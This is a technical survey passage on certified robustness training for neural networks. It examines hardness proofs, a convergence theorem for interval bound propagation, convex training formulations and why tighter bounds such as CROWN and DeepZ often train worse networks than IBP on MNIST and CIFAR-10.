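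The other way is to split the input region, as branch and bound does, until each piece keeps a convex shape through all the layers, which makes the bounds on every piece exact. Mao and colleagues prove that the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation, and they give an example in which it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. They assume that a single-neuron method keeps splitting until no unstable neurons are left, but a practical verifier stops as soon as its lower bound on the margin is positive. The saving in practice could therefore be much smaller, and the layer-by-layer relaxation takes more computation per piece.

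Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest that networks trained with multi-neuron relaxations might reach better certified accuracy, since such networks can represent any piecewise linear function with exact bounds on a given region. They leave the algorithms to future work, and the training methods they survey all use single-neuron relaxations.

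## What is proved about finding such weights

The existence proofs show how to build the networks, but these networks are far too large to use. A faster procedure might still find suitable weights for a network of reasonable size. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues proved that, for one version of the task, no fast procedure exists unless P = NP, which very few computer scientists believe. However, a 2022 theorem guarantees that gradient descent on the IBP loss succeeds, but the guarantee covers only extremely small radii.

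### Approximating the range of a network

The hardness proof concerns a simpler task called range approximation. Take a network f that maps m inputs between 0 and 1 to an output between 0 and 1. Let l and u be its smallest and largest outputs, and choose a tolerance δ. The task is to find two numbers a ≤ b such that

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ [a, b] ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

This is the condition from the existence theorem, but for only one box, the whole input space. Any method of finding a and b is allowed. If δ is at least 1/2, a = b = 1/2 is always correct. For every smaller δ, the task is NP-hard.

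NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Whether a box contains an adversarial example is such a question, since the example itself is the proof. coNP contains the questions for which a "no" has such a proof, including whether a network is robust on a box. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions of the form "is there an A such that every B has some property?" and their negations. Wang and colleagues prove that range approximation is at least as hard as everything in NP and coNP, and that it lies within the second level if the network runs in polynomial time and its inputs have finite precision.

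They describe the task as strictly harder than NP-complete problems, assuming that coNP is not contained in NP. But the extra difficulty is slight. To locate u, one can ask whether any input gives an output above 0.5, then above 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. Each question is in NP, and six of them locate u to within 0.01. About a dozen calls to a perfect solver for NP problems would therefore be enough to approximate the range.

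The proof of hardness starts from 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of k clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Wang and colleagues turn the formula into a network with one input x per variable, using 1 − x for the negation, and three layers of steep steps:

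- The first layer returns at least 0.5 for a true literal and between −0.2 and −0.1 for a false one.
- The three values in a clause then add up to at least 0.1 if any literal is true and at most −0.3 if none is. The second layer turns the first case into a number between 1/(2k) and 1/k and the second into −1 or less.
- If every clause holds, the sum over clauses is at least 1/2. If one fails, the others add at most (k − 1)/k to its −1, so the sum is negative. The third layer maps these cases to outputs above 1/2 + δ and below 1/2 − δ.

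The network's largest output therefore exceeds 1/2 + δ if the formula is satisfiable and is at most 1/2 − δ if it isn't. Knowing that maximum to within δ is enough to tell whether the formula is satisfiable.

If a polynomial-time procedure could turn any network f into a network N whose IBP bounds match the range of f to within δ on every box, then P would equal NP. One could build the network for a formula, apply the procedure, and run IBP once on the whole input space, and the bounds would show whether the formula is satisfiable. The same argument works for any verifier that runs in polynomial time, so using a tighter relaxation than IBP would not help.

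A variation on this argument suggests that for some functions a small N doesn't exist, rather than merely being hard to find. We can add inputs to f that switch clauses on and off, so that one network covers every formula with m variables. The network remains fairly small, since there are only about 1.3m³ possible clauses. If this f had a small counterpart N with tight bounds on all boxes, one IBP pass through N would decide any of these formulas, with the switches fixed and the variables ranging from 0 to 1. 3SAT would then have small circuits, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. So for some functions, tight bounds on every box probably require a network that grows faster than any polynomial, and the enormous size of the 2019 construction is probably at least partly unavoidable.

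### What this implies for training

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that constructing a provably robust network is hard even for someone who already has a robust one is stronger than their proof supports. The proof requires N to reproduce the range of f on every box, including the whole input space. But by their own definition, a provably robust network only has to be certifiable at radius ε on a given finite set of inputs, and the robust network they promise only has to agree with f on those inputs. The bump network from the previous section meets both conditions, and it can be built without a search from the labels that f gives to these inputs.

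The difficulty, then, lies in copying a given function everywhere, which training never has to do. Training can produce any function that fits the labels, including one that is easy to bound. The theorem doesn't establish whether such functions also classify new images well.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) studied the problem of deciding whether a network has parameters that keep its prediction the same at every point in the box around one given input. This problem has the form "is there an A such that a condition holds for every B", and they proved that it is among the hardest problems of that form. Their proof encodes a formula with two groups of variables, using the network's parameters for the first group and its inputs for the second. At the centre of the box, the network returns class 0 whatever its parameters. Elsewhere it returns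 class 1 exactly when the formula is true, so a parameter setting is robust exactly when it makes the formula false for every choice of the second group.

The proof requires that the parameters take only the values 0 and 1 and that everything else in the network is fixed. In ordinary training, setting the last layer's weights to zero would make the prediction constant and therefore robust everywhere. This would count as a solution because Marro and Lombardi impose no accuracy requirement. The hardness comes from restricting the parameters, so it implies little about training a network whose weights are all free.

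Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their result holds only in the worst case, but expect it to matter in practice. They point out that "exists, for all" problems on Boolean formulas are much harder to solve in practice than plain satisfiability problems, and suggest this is one reason researchers keep breaking new defences. However, certified training with IBP avoids the inner "for all". Given the weights, a single IBP pass over the training images is enough to check whether IBP certifies them all. So for weights of limited precision, deciding whether IBP-certifiable weights exist is in NP.

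Ordinary training is also hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest about networks with two hidden units and one output unit, all of which output only 0 or 1. Even for networks this small, deciding whether some choice of weights classifies a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete. Yet gradient descent routinely fits ordinary networks to their training data. Worst-case hardness applies to both ordinary and certified training, so it can't explain why certified training does so much worse.

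Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained with MTL-IBP, a method that mixes a loss from an attack with the IBP loss. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks undecided, or about 5%. The rate was 14.33% in the worst case, and Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed these networks for the competition, considers such timeouts a major obstacle to further progress. But although verification is NP-hard in general, α,β-CROWN decided about 95% of the tasks because training had produced networks suited to the verifier.

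Some hardness proofs let the learner choose any function. Marro and Lombardi cite Degwekar and colleagues, who in 2019 constructed classification tasks from cryptography. On these tasks, learning a classifier with 99% robust accuracy is as hard as Learning Parity with Noise, a problem with no known fast algorithm. A similar result for photographs would be an obstacle to certified training, but there is no sign that CIFAR-10 resembles those tasks.

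### A convergence theorem for IBP training

In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) gave the first proof that IBP training can succeed. Earlier proofs covered ordinary and adversarial training. The proofs for adversarial training do not apply to IBP because they rely on an actual perturbed input, and the worst case that IBP computes generally does not correspond to any input.

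The network has one hidden layer of m ReLUs:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_r R(w_r · x), summed over the neurons r.

The entries of each weight vector w_r start as independent standard normal numbers, and each output weight a_r is +1 or −1 at random. Training changes only the w_r. There are two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1, so the margin is y f(x). For training image x_i, IBP gives the lower bound

u_i = (1/√m) [Σ R(w_r · x_i − ε‖w_r‖₁) − Σ R(w_r · x_i + ε‖w_r‖₁)].

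The first sum covers the neurons that push the output towards the correct label, and the second covers those that push it away. The norm ‖w_r‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_r. The loss L is the sum of log(1 + exp(−u_i)) over the n training images. The radius stays fixed, and training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The proof follows the bounds u_i instead of the weights. During training they change according to

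du_i/dt = Σ H_ij g_j, summed over the images j, where g_j = 1/(1 + exp(u_j)).

The factor g_j is close to 1 when the bound for image j is very negative, 1/2 when the bound is zero, and close to 0 when the bound is large. H_ij is the inner product of the gradients of u_i and u_j, and measures how much a step that improves the bound for image j also improves it for image i. The table of all the H_ij is called a Gram matrix.

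The loss falls at the rate Σ g_i H_ij g_j, summed over all pairs of images. If the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least λ, this rate is at least λ Σ g_j². While IBP fails to certify some image j, g_j is at least 1/2, so the loss falls at a rate of at least λ/4 and training can't get stuck at a local minimum. Since the loss can't fall below zero, IBP must certify every training image by time 4L(0)/λ, where L(0) is the initial loss.

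The proof must still show that the smallest eigenvalue of H stays positive. For an infinitely wide network, H has a fixed value at the start, and its smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive if no point in one image's box is a multiple of a point in another's. For a wide finite network, the smallest eigenvalue at the start is at least ¾λ₀ with high probability. During training, H changes mainly when neurons switch on or off for some image. If every w_r stays close to its starting point, few neurons switch and the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2. Each neuron in a wide network contributes little to the output, so its w_r moves slowly, covering a distance at most proportional to nt/√m by time t. The argument therefore holds for a time that grows with √m, and training succeeds if it certifies every image within that time.

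### Why more width does not help

Ordinary training always has enough time if the network is wide enough. The starting loss does not depend on the width, because the outputs of neurons with random signs largely cancel.

With IBP, every error lowers the bound u_i, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. IBP subtracts ε‖w_r‖₁ from the input of every neuron that pushes the output towards the correct label and adds it to the input of every neuron that pushes the output away from it. On average, u_i starts at about −√m × ε‖w_r‖₁/2. For a CIFAR-10 image, ‖w_r‖₁ is about 0.8 × 3,072, or 2,450, so ε‖w_r‖₁ is about 19 at a radius of 2/255. This means u_i starts near −960 with 10,000 neurons and near −9,600 with a million, while the actual output is typically no more than a few dozen in both cases.

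The starting loss, and with it the time that training needs, thus grows with √m, just like the time available. Extra width therefore can't make up for a radius that is too large. Comparing the two rates of growth gives the condition

ε < C p² λ₀² / (d^2.5 n⁴),

where d is the number of input coordinates, p is the allowed probability of failure and C is a constant. Below this limit some finite width is sufficient, but the width required grows without bound as ε approaches the limit. (A second condition on ε is milder at the sizes discussed here.)

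The published theorem has n³ where its proof gives n⁴. The proof also omits a factor for the length of the input vectors, and its claim that the loss falls exponentially depends on a reversed inequality. The argument above doesn't need that inequality, and the other two corrections only lower the limit.

### The radius limit for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072 and n = 50,000. In the published form of the condition, the leading term 1/(d^2.5 n³) is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, and with n⁴ it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. The usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255, or about 0.008 and 0.03. The other factors are too small to make up the difference. The eigenvalue λ₀ is at most about d/2, or 1,536, which would raise 1.5 × 10⁻²³ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Using only two of the ten classes, as the theorem strictly requires, gives a leading term of 2 × 10⁻²¹. Even in double-precision arithmetic, adding 10⁻²³ to a pixel value of 0.5 has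 no effect.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover any radius used in practice. But its condition is sufficient, not necessary, so training may still succeed at larger radii. For ordinary training, where ε is zero, the same proof requires a width of d³n⁸/(λ₀⁴p⁴). The numerator alone is about 10⁴⁸, yet ordinary training works with a few hundred or thousand neurons per layer. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite other proofs for ordinary training in which the required width grows only as a power of the logarithm of n. No one seems to have made a similar improvement for IBP training or extended the theorem to deeper networks.

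The proof also has little in common with how certified training works in practice. It keeps every weight vector close to its random start and allows only radii so small that the intervals are almost single points. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, the bounds became useful because training changed the weights substantially. Convergence in the theorem means only that the bounds become positive on the training images, not that they become tight.

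Wang, Shi and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish the digits 2 and 5 in MNIST, keeping the radius fixed for all 70 passes through the data. At ε = 0.04 the training error remained far from zero even with 80,000 neurons, and at larger radii it was close to 50%, about the same as guessing. They consider this consistent with their theorem, and it is, but successful training would also have been consistent with it, because the leading term for this data set is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

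A rough calculation suggests a more direct explanation. With random weights and ε = 0.04, ε‖w_r‖₁ is about 25, while w_r · x for a typical MNIST image has a standard deviation of about 9. So in the interval bound, fewer than 1% of the neurons that favour the correct label are active at the start of training. Gradient descent can then lower the loss mainly by switching off the neurons that count against the label, which may produce a network with constant output.

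IBP training succeeded on all ten digits at ε = 0.1 in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, who used a deeper network and increased the radius gradually. The failure therefore doesn't mean that the radius is too large for the data.

Two later convergence analyses, in *FullCert* (2024) and *MIBP-Cert* (2024), concern a different problem that is also called certified training. They seek guarantees against changes to the training data, so the weights themselves become intervals. Interval subtraction, which turned x − x into [−1, 1] in the earlier example, can make these intervals grow at every step until training diverges. *MIBP-Cert* reduces the problem with tighter bounds that take more computation. In IBP training the weights are ordinary numbers and each step starts with fresh intervals, so errors can't build up in this way.

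### Convex programmes for small networks

For networks with one hidden layer, convex optimization can also find the best weights, without gradient descent. The loss is not a convex function of the weights, so a search may get stuck. But for a given training set, there are only finitely many patterns of which images turn a ReLU on and which turn it off. Once the pattern is fixed, the ReLU is linear. Using separate variables for each pattern makes training a convex problem, and standard solvers can find its global optimum. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) restates a theorem by Pilanci and Ergen that the convex problem and the original one have the same optimal value if the hidden layer is wide enough.

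*Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021) extended this approach to adversarial training. The robust version requires each neuron to stay either active or inactive throughout the box around each training image, which makes the exact worst case easy to compute. This excludes networks with unstable neurons, some of which may be better. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that the convex optimum is an upper bound on the optimal adversarial training loss, and that the gap disappears as the radius approaches zero.

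Unlike the theorem for gradient descent, these programmes guarantee a global optimum at any radius, but only for their own restricted problem. They are also very large, because the number of patterns grows exponentially with the rank of the data matrix, which can reach 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Practical versions use a random sample of patterns and reportedly work well, but their solution is optimal only among networks built from the sampled patterns.

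## Why training with tighter bounds gives worse networks

Training with tighter bounds has often produced worse networks than training with IBP, the loosest verifier in common use, even though a tighter verifier should sacrifice less accuracy just to improve the bound. Melis and colleagues observed in 2026 that IBP was still at the core of all recent leading methods, and De Palma attributes its popularity to "favorable optimization properties".

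*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) compared five bounds on the same networks and data. It concluded that training with tight bounds gives poor results because the bounds are hard to optimize with gradient descent, and it proposed two reasons for this difficulty.

### Five bounds on the same networks

The five bounds differ mainly in how they treat an unstable ReLU, whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. They enclose its output as follows, where λ = u/(u − l).

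| Bound | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | u |
| hBox | 0 | u |
| DeepZ | λz | λ(z − l) |
| CROWN | 0 if u ≤ −l, otherwise z | λ(z − l) |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | as CROWN | as CROWN |

Unlike IBP, the other four write each neuron's limits as linear expressions in the previous layer's neurons and substitute backwards until only the inputs remain. This preserves relations between neurons, so that x − x comes out as 0. hBox loses these relations at every unstable ReLU but keeps them elsewhere. CROWN-IBP (R) takes the l and u of the hidden layers from IBP and substitutes backwards only once, from the output, which makes it much cheaper than CROWN. (The "R" distinguishes it from the mixed CROWN-IBP method, which moves from this bound to IBP's during training.)

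Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness by trying to certify the test images for one ordinarily trained MNIST network with each bound at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07. The tightness score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. They then trained networks on the worst-case loss from each bound and certified each network with the bound used to train it. The table gives certified accuracies in percent, at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

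| Training bound | Tightness | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, dense | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 74.0 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 57.0 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 64.2 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 57.3 | out of memory |

On the convolutional network, the methods rank in almost exactly the reverse order of their tightness. IBP also came first in all but one of the tests on two other data sets, pictures of clothing and pictures of house numbers. The exception was a dense network for the clothing pictures, on which CROWN-IBP (R) certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

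The comparison is fairest on MNIST, where Jovanović and colleagues trained every network for 200 passes through the data and tuned the learning rate, schedule and regularisation separately for each bound. On CIFAR-10 they followed earlier papers, so IBP and CROWN-IBP (R) had 3,200 passes, while hBox and DeepZ had only 240 and used random projections to save computation. The CIFAR-10 gaps may partly reflect these differences in training.

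Only the IBP runs were repeated with different random seeds, because the others took too much compute. The IBP figures for MNIST are the best of ten runs. The averages were 86.1% for the convolutional network and 70.7% for the dense one, and using the average removes IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP (R) on the dense network. IBP's lead of 16 points or more over CROWN and DeepZ on the convolutional network is far too large to be affected by the choice between best and average.

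One could also object that certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. The DeepZ-trained convolutional network withstood a PGD attack on 87.0% of the test images, but DeepZ certified only 69.8%. A complete verifier might have closed much of that gap.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) removed this problem by certifying every network with the same complete verifier. It used a small convolutional network and left out DeepZ. On MNIST at 0.3, training on IBP gave 77.23% certified accuracy, CROWN-IBP (R) 70.55%, CROWN 66.69% and hBox 57.86%. Adversarial accuracy was within a tenth of a point of certified accuracy in each case, so a better verifier could have certified almost no additional images, and the networks trained on tighter bounds were in fact less robust.

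### What a perfect optimiser would do

Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one bound is at least as tight as another on every network, then the best certified accuracy any weights can reach is at least as high with the tighter bound. This is because, on the weights where the looser bound certifies the most images, the tighter bound certifies all of those images too, and it may certify even more on other weights.

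Balauca and colleagues note that, of the alternatives they compare, only hBox is known to be tighter than IBP on every network. The others are tighter on average but can be looser on particular weights. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained an MNIST network with IBP at a radius of 0.3. On that network, IBP certified 89.32% of the test images, CROWN 34.74%, and a bound equivalent to DeepZ 2.23%. The theorem therefore does not apply to CROWN or DeepZ, and there might be no weights on which they do as well as IBP does on networks trained with it.

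The theorem does apply to hBox, and IBP training found the better weights. When Jovanović and colleagues certified the IBP-trained convolutional network with hBox, they got 86.8%, against 83.7% for the network trained on hBox. The same kind of comparison works for every pair of bounds, and it is more informative about CROWN than the theorem is. The last column of the next table gives the best result among networks trained on any one of the other four bounds.

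| Bound used to certify, MNIST at 0.3 | Network | Trained on the same bound | Trained on another bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| hBox | convolutional | 83.7 | 86.8 (IBP) |
| hBox | dense | 57.0 | 74.0 (IBP) |
| CROWN | convolutional | 70.2 | 74.0 (DeepZ) |
| CROWN | dense | 57.3 | 63.5 (DeepZ) |
| DeepZ | convolutional | 69.8 | 65.2 (CROWN) |
| DeepZ | dense | 64.2 | 54.3 (CROWN) |

(The published table has the labels of its CROWN and DeepZ columns the wrong way round, as a comparison with the main results shows. The figures here correct this.)

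So for hBox and CROWN, the same architecture has weights that certify more test images under that bound than the weights found by training on it. A poor score alone would not show that training had missed better weights. The evidence is limited because it counts test images, whereas training minimises a loss on the training images. With the same weights, the hBox loss is never higher than the IBP loss, so a perfect optimiser would reach an hBox loss at least as low, but the weights with the lowest loss need not certify the most new images. This seems unlikely to explain a gap of 17 points on the dense network.

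There is no such evidence for DeepZ. None of the other networks did better under DeepZ than the one trained with it, so its poor results could mean either that training failed to find good weights or that no weights suit DeepZ at this radius.

### Bounds that jump

Jovanović and colleagues' first explanation is that some bounds give discontinuous losses, so an arbitrarily small change in the weights can change the loss by a large amount. They show this for CROWN with a single neuron whose output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only weight. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum output is always 1, because some x makes the ReLU output 0.

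The input to the ReLU runs from w − 1 to w + 1. CROWN uses either 0 or z = x + w as the lower limit on the ReLU, whichever gives the smaller area between the limits. When w is zero or negative, it uses 0, and the lower bound on the output is 0 + 1 = 1. When w is positive, it uses z, which can be as low as w − 1, so the bound is (w − 1) + 1 = w. As w rises past 0, the bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0, although the network has hardly changed. The two areas are equal at w = 0, but the two lower limits give very different bounds.

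DeepZ uses λz, where λ = (w + 1)/2 here, and its lower bound works out as (1 + w²)/2.

| w | True minimum | IBP | CROWN | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50005 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The example also shows how IBP can be better than a supposedly tighter bound. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, and IBP's lower limit is never negative either, while the lower limits z and λz can be negative.

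Just to the left of w = 0, CROWN's bound is flat, so the gradient doesn't reflect the drop at w = 0. If training on another image pushes w slightly above 0, the loss on this image suddenly rises.

hBox has jumps for a different reason. Take two copies of the neuron, R(x + w) and R(x + w), and subtract one from the other. The true result is 0. While the neurons are unstable, hBox treats them as unrelated and gets a lower bound of −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons become active for every x, hBox recognises that they are identical, and the bound jumps to 0. The slope just before the jump points the wrong way, because reducing w slightly improves the bound while increasing it a little further would make it exact.

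The bounds computed by IBP and DeepZ have no jumps. IBP builds its bounds from sums, products and ReLUs, which are all continuous. DeepZ treats stable and unstable neurons differently, but the two treatments agree at the border, because the slope λ approaches 1 as the lower bound l approaches 0, and approaches 0 as the upper bound u approaches 0.

These jumps also occur in real networks. During training on MNIST, Jovanović and colleagues repeatedly evaluated the loss at 500 points along a short line in the gradient direction and looked for sudden changes. hBox had many jumps at the start, when neurons often switched between stable and unstable, and fewer later on. CROWN had more, since a larger share of its neurons remained unstable. By the end of training, networks trained on CROWN or hBox had few jumps under their own bound but still performed poorly. Jovanović and colleagues suggest the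 damage had occurred earlier. This is plausible, but counting jumps at different times doesn't show which ones did harm.

### Bounds that bend

DeepZ has no jumps and still did badly, so Jovanović and colleagues proposed another explanation, which they call sensitivity. To define it, they move the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient, keep the other weights fixed, and write the output bounds as a function of δ. For all five relaxations, this function consists of pieces that are ratios of two polynomials. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have.

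IBP has a sensitivity of 1. Its bounds on the first layer's outputs are linear in δ. Later affine layers only add multiples of such bounds together, and a ReLU either passes a bound on or replaces it with 0, so the result is made up of connected straight segments. hBox also has a sensitivity of 1.

For DeepZ and CROWN, the degree grows at each layer:

- The first affine layer gives bounds that are linear in δ. The factor λ = u/(u − l) is then a ratio of linear expressions, and multiplying it by z gives degree 2.
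- The next affine layer adds up M such ratios, one per neuron. Their denominators differ, so putting the sum over a common denominator gives degree 2M.
- If the bounds entering a later ReLU have degree N, λ has degree up to 2N, and λz up to 3N. The affine layer that follows multiplies this by M again.

With B such later blocks of a ReLU and an affine layer, the sensitivity is

2 × 3^B × M^(B+1).

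Jovanović and colleagues count affine and ReLU layers separately, so a network with five layers of 100 neurons has three affine layers and two ReLU layers. B is therefore 1, and the sensitivity is 2 × 3 × 100² = 60,000. CROWN-IBP (R) has a lower sensitivity, 20,100, because the l and u in λ come from IBP and remain linear in δ.

A ratio of high-degree polynomials can have many peaks and valleys, and gradient descent can get stuck in the valleys. Jovanović and colleagues give an example in which gradient ascent on a DeepZ bound stops at a poor local maximum, while the same procedure with IBP gets past it. They chose this example from a set of small random networks because it illustrated the point best, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

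The figure of 60,000 is much weaker evidence than it looks. It is an upper limit on the degree, and even a high-degree function may be nearly straight if its higher coefficients are small. It also leaves out the places where the pieces meet. A chain of straight segments can have any number of local minima, so a sensitivity of 1 doesn't guarantee that IBP is easy to optimise. If all the weights varied instead of only the first layer's, IBP's pieces would bend too, with degree up to 3 in this network. When Jovanović and colleagues tracked sensitivity during training, they counted the layers that contained unstable neurons and put this number into the formula, rather than measuring how much the loss bent.

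Of the five bounds, only IBP is both continuous and insensitive, but these two properties do not explain the order among the other four. CROWN-IBP (R) has jumps and high sensitivity, yet it beat DeepZ, which has no jumps, in all six comparisons. hBox has jumps but not high sensitivity, and it came second on the convolutional MNIST network and last on the dense one. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that counting the jumps and comparing the actual degrees could explain some of these differences, but they acknowledge that the effect of each property is hard to quantify and depends on the setting.

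### Adding jumps on purpose

Comparing existing bounds can't isolate the effect of jumps, because the bounds also differ in tightness and in everything else. Jovanović and colleagues therefore made versions of IBP that are deliberately worse. LooseIBP-C widens every interval [l, u] by ω on each side before each ReLU, which makes the bounds looser but keeps them continuous. LooseIBP-DC widens the interval by only a fraction of ω. On the lower side, the widening is

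ω × (⌈F × l⌉ − F × l),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. This fraction falls to 0 as l rises towards a multiple of 1/F and jumps back to 1 just beyond it. A larger F therefore gives more jumps with about the same average tightness. LooseIBP-DC is always tighter than LooseIBP-C, so if it trains worse networks, its discontinuity must be to blame.

The table shows the average certified accuracy over four runs on the convolutional MNIST network at a radius of 0.3.

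| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| continuous | 85.4 | 80.0 | 73.4 |
| F = 1 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| F = 100 | 86.1 | 79.9 | 68.0 |
| F = 1,000 | 86.1 | 57.0 | 11.3 |

Tiny jumps, as at ω = 0.01, do no harm. When jumps are large but rare, the gain in tightness outweighs the harm they do. Large, frequent jumps badly damage training. At ω = 2 and F = 1,000, training fails completely, and the network scores 11.3%, which it could get by giving the same answer for every image.

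This experiment is the most direct evidence that a tighter bound can produce a worse network because of the shape of its loss, but it changes the bound's slope as well as the number of jumps. Between jumps, the widened bound moves 1 + ωF times as fast as l, so with ω = 1 and F = 1,000 the slope is about a thousand times steeper than the overall trend. Gradient descent uses only this slope. The failures may therefore come from misleading slopes as much as from the jumps themselves, although the two always occur together in a bound that keeps jumping back. The artificial jumps may also differ from those of CROWN or hBox in size or number, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm jumps did in the original comparison.

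### Attempts to repair the bounds

Jovanović and colleagues searched systematically for ways to remove jumps and sensitivity from a tight bound, which should improve training if those properties are the problem. They combined different lower and upper limits for neurons that are always active, always inactive or unstable, and discarded combinations that were unsound or clearly inferior to another. They also tried versions that change gradually from one limit to another. None of these bounds beat IBP on either MNIST network.

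Attempts to repair the bounds kept causing new problems. CROWN jumps because it switches between the lower limits 0 and z. Always using z for unstable neurons removes this switch but moves the jump to u = 0. A neuron that is inactive throughout the box has an output of exactly 0, but once it becomes slightly unstable, the limit z allows values down to l. Using z for inactive neurons as well removes the jump but makes the bound extremely loose, since it allows large negative outputs from neurons that always output 0. A similar repair of hBox gave a bound with a tightness score of 0.00. Other versions were both continuous and insensitive, as IBP is, but lost most of their tightness.

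These failures neither support nor undermine the explanation, because every repair also changed the tightness. Training with a bound that is tight, continuous and insensitive would test the explanation properly, but this search did not find one.

Jovanović and colleagues tested whether their MNIST results depended on the training set-up. They tried four other ways of setting the initial weights, a different regulariser, double and half the learning rate, plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam (an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight), and training on only 10%, 30% or 50% of the images. On the convolutional network, IBP never fell below 80.7% and neither CROWN nor DeepZ rose above 70.6%, so IBP's advantage over them did not depend on one initialisation or optimiser.

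hBox varied more. With a doubled learning rate it fell from 83.7% to 69.0%, and with a halved one it rose to 85.9%, just below IBP's 86.6%. With half of the training images it was slightly ahead of IBP. So most of hBox's disadvantage on this network comes from the step size, which is what one would expect if the weights are within reach and the search is missing them. The dense network gave less consistent results. Under plain stochastic gradient descent IBP fell to 23.8% and the other four bounds to 11.3% or less, and with a doubled learning rate CROWN-IBP (R) reached 70.3% while IBP reached 61.1%.

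### Smoothness and the size of the radius

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They argue that smoothness matters as well as tightness, meaning that the loss and its gradient should change little from one training step to the next.

Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with several bounds, increasing the perturbation radius from 0 to 8/255. At first, tighter bounds gave a lower loss (1.64 with IBP, 1.20 with CROWN-IBP (R) and 0.85 with the equivalent of DeepZ), but the order reversed as the radius grew. They also measured how much the loss varied along the gradient direction and how far the gradient turned between consecutive steps. Both stayed small for IBP, while the other bounds had much less stable gradients during part of the ramp-up.

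They support this with two theorems. Certified training takes each step to reduce the loss at the current radius, but it is meant to reduce the loss at the final radius. Their first theorem shows that, for suitable step sizes, the reduction at the final radius is larger when the gradients at the two radii point in similar directions and when the loss curves less. Their second theorem concerns the source of the curvature. Every bound of this kind has the form

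largest value of g · x′ + b over the points x′ in the box,

where g and b depend on the weights. The theorem limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and two of its three terms depend on how g varies with the weights. IBP uses only flat limits, so its g is always zero and both terms vanish.

This argument proves less than Lee and colleagues claim. With IBP the whole bound is contained in b, and they assume without proof that the gradient of b changes slowly. IBP's advantage follows only if the constant in this assumption is about as small for IBP as for the other bounds. Jovanović and colleagues also object that the theorem assumes continuity, which hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) lack. The measurements are better evidence than the theorem. But a loss may vary a lot along the gradient because it jumps or bends, so we can't use these measurements to distinguish between the two explanations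 of Jovanović and colleagues.

Lee and colleagues then changed the loss's smoothness directly by varying how often CROWN-IBP (R) gives unstable neurons the sloping lower limit z instead of the flat limit 0. The loss became smoother as they used more flat limits, but using only flat limits loosened the bound and produced worse networks. They therefore designed a bound that starts each lower limit at a random slope between 0 and 1, then takes one gradient step to tighten the result. This step usually leads to flat limits. In the one-neuron example above, the procedure always picks the flat limit and gives the exact bound of 1, so CROWN's jump disappears.

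The following certified accuracies are for their shallower CIFAR-10 network.

| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP (R) | DeepZ equivalent | Lee and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61 | 49.85 | 51.50 | 50.58 |
| 4/255 | 37.20 | 35.53 | 38.12 | 38.48 |
| 6/255 | 31.21 | 28.96 | 30.97 | 33.10 |
| 8/255 | 29.05 | 24.63 | 26.98 | 30.30 |
| 16/255 | 21.74 | 15.58 | 17.93 | 22.13 |

Their bound beats IBP at every radius, which is good evidence that tight bounds don't in themselves make training worse. It is smoother than CROWN-IBP (R) and, on the network where they compared the two, also tighter, so we can't credit the improvement to smoothness alone.

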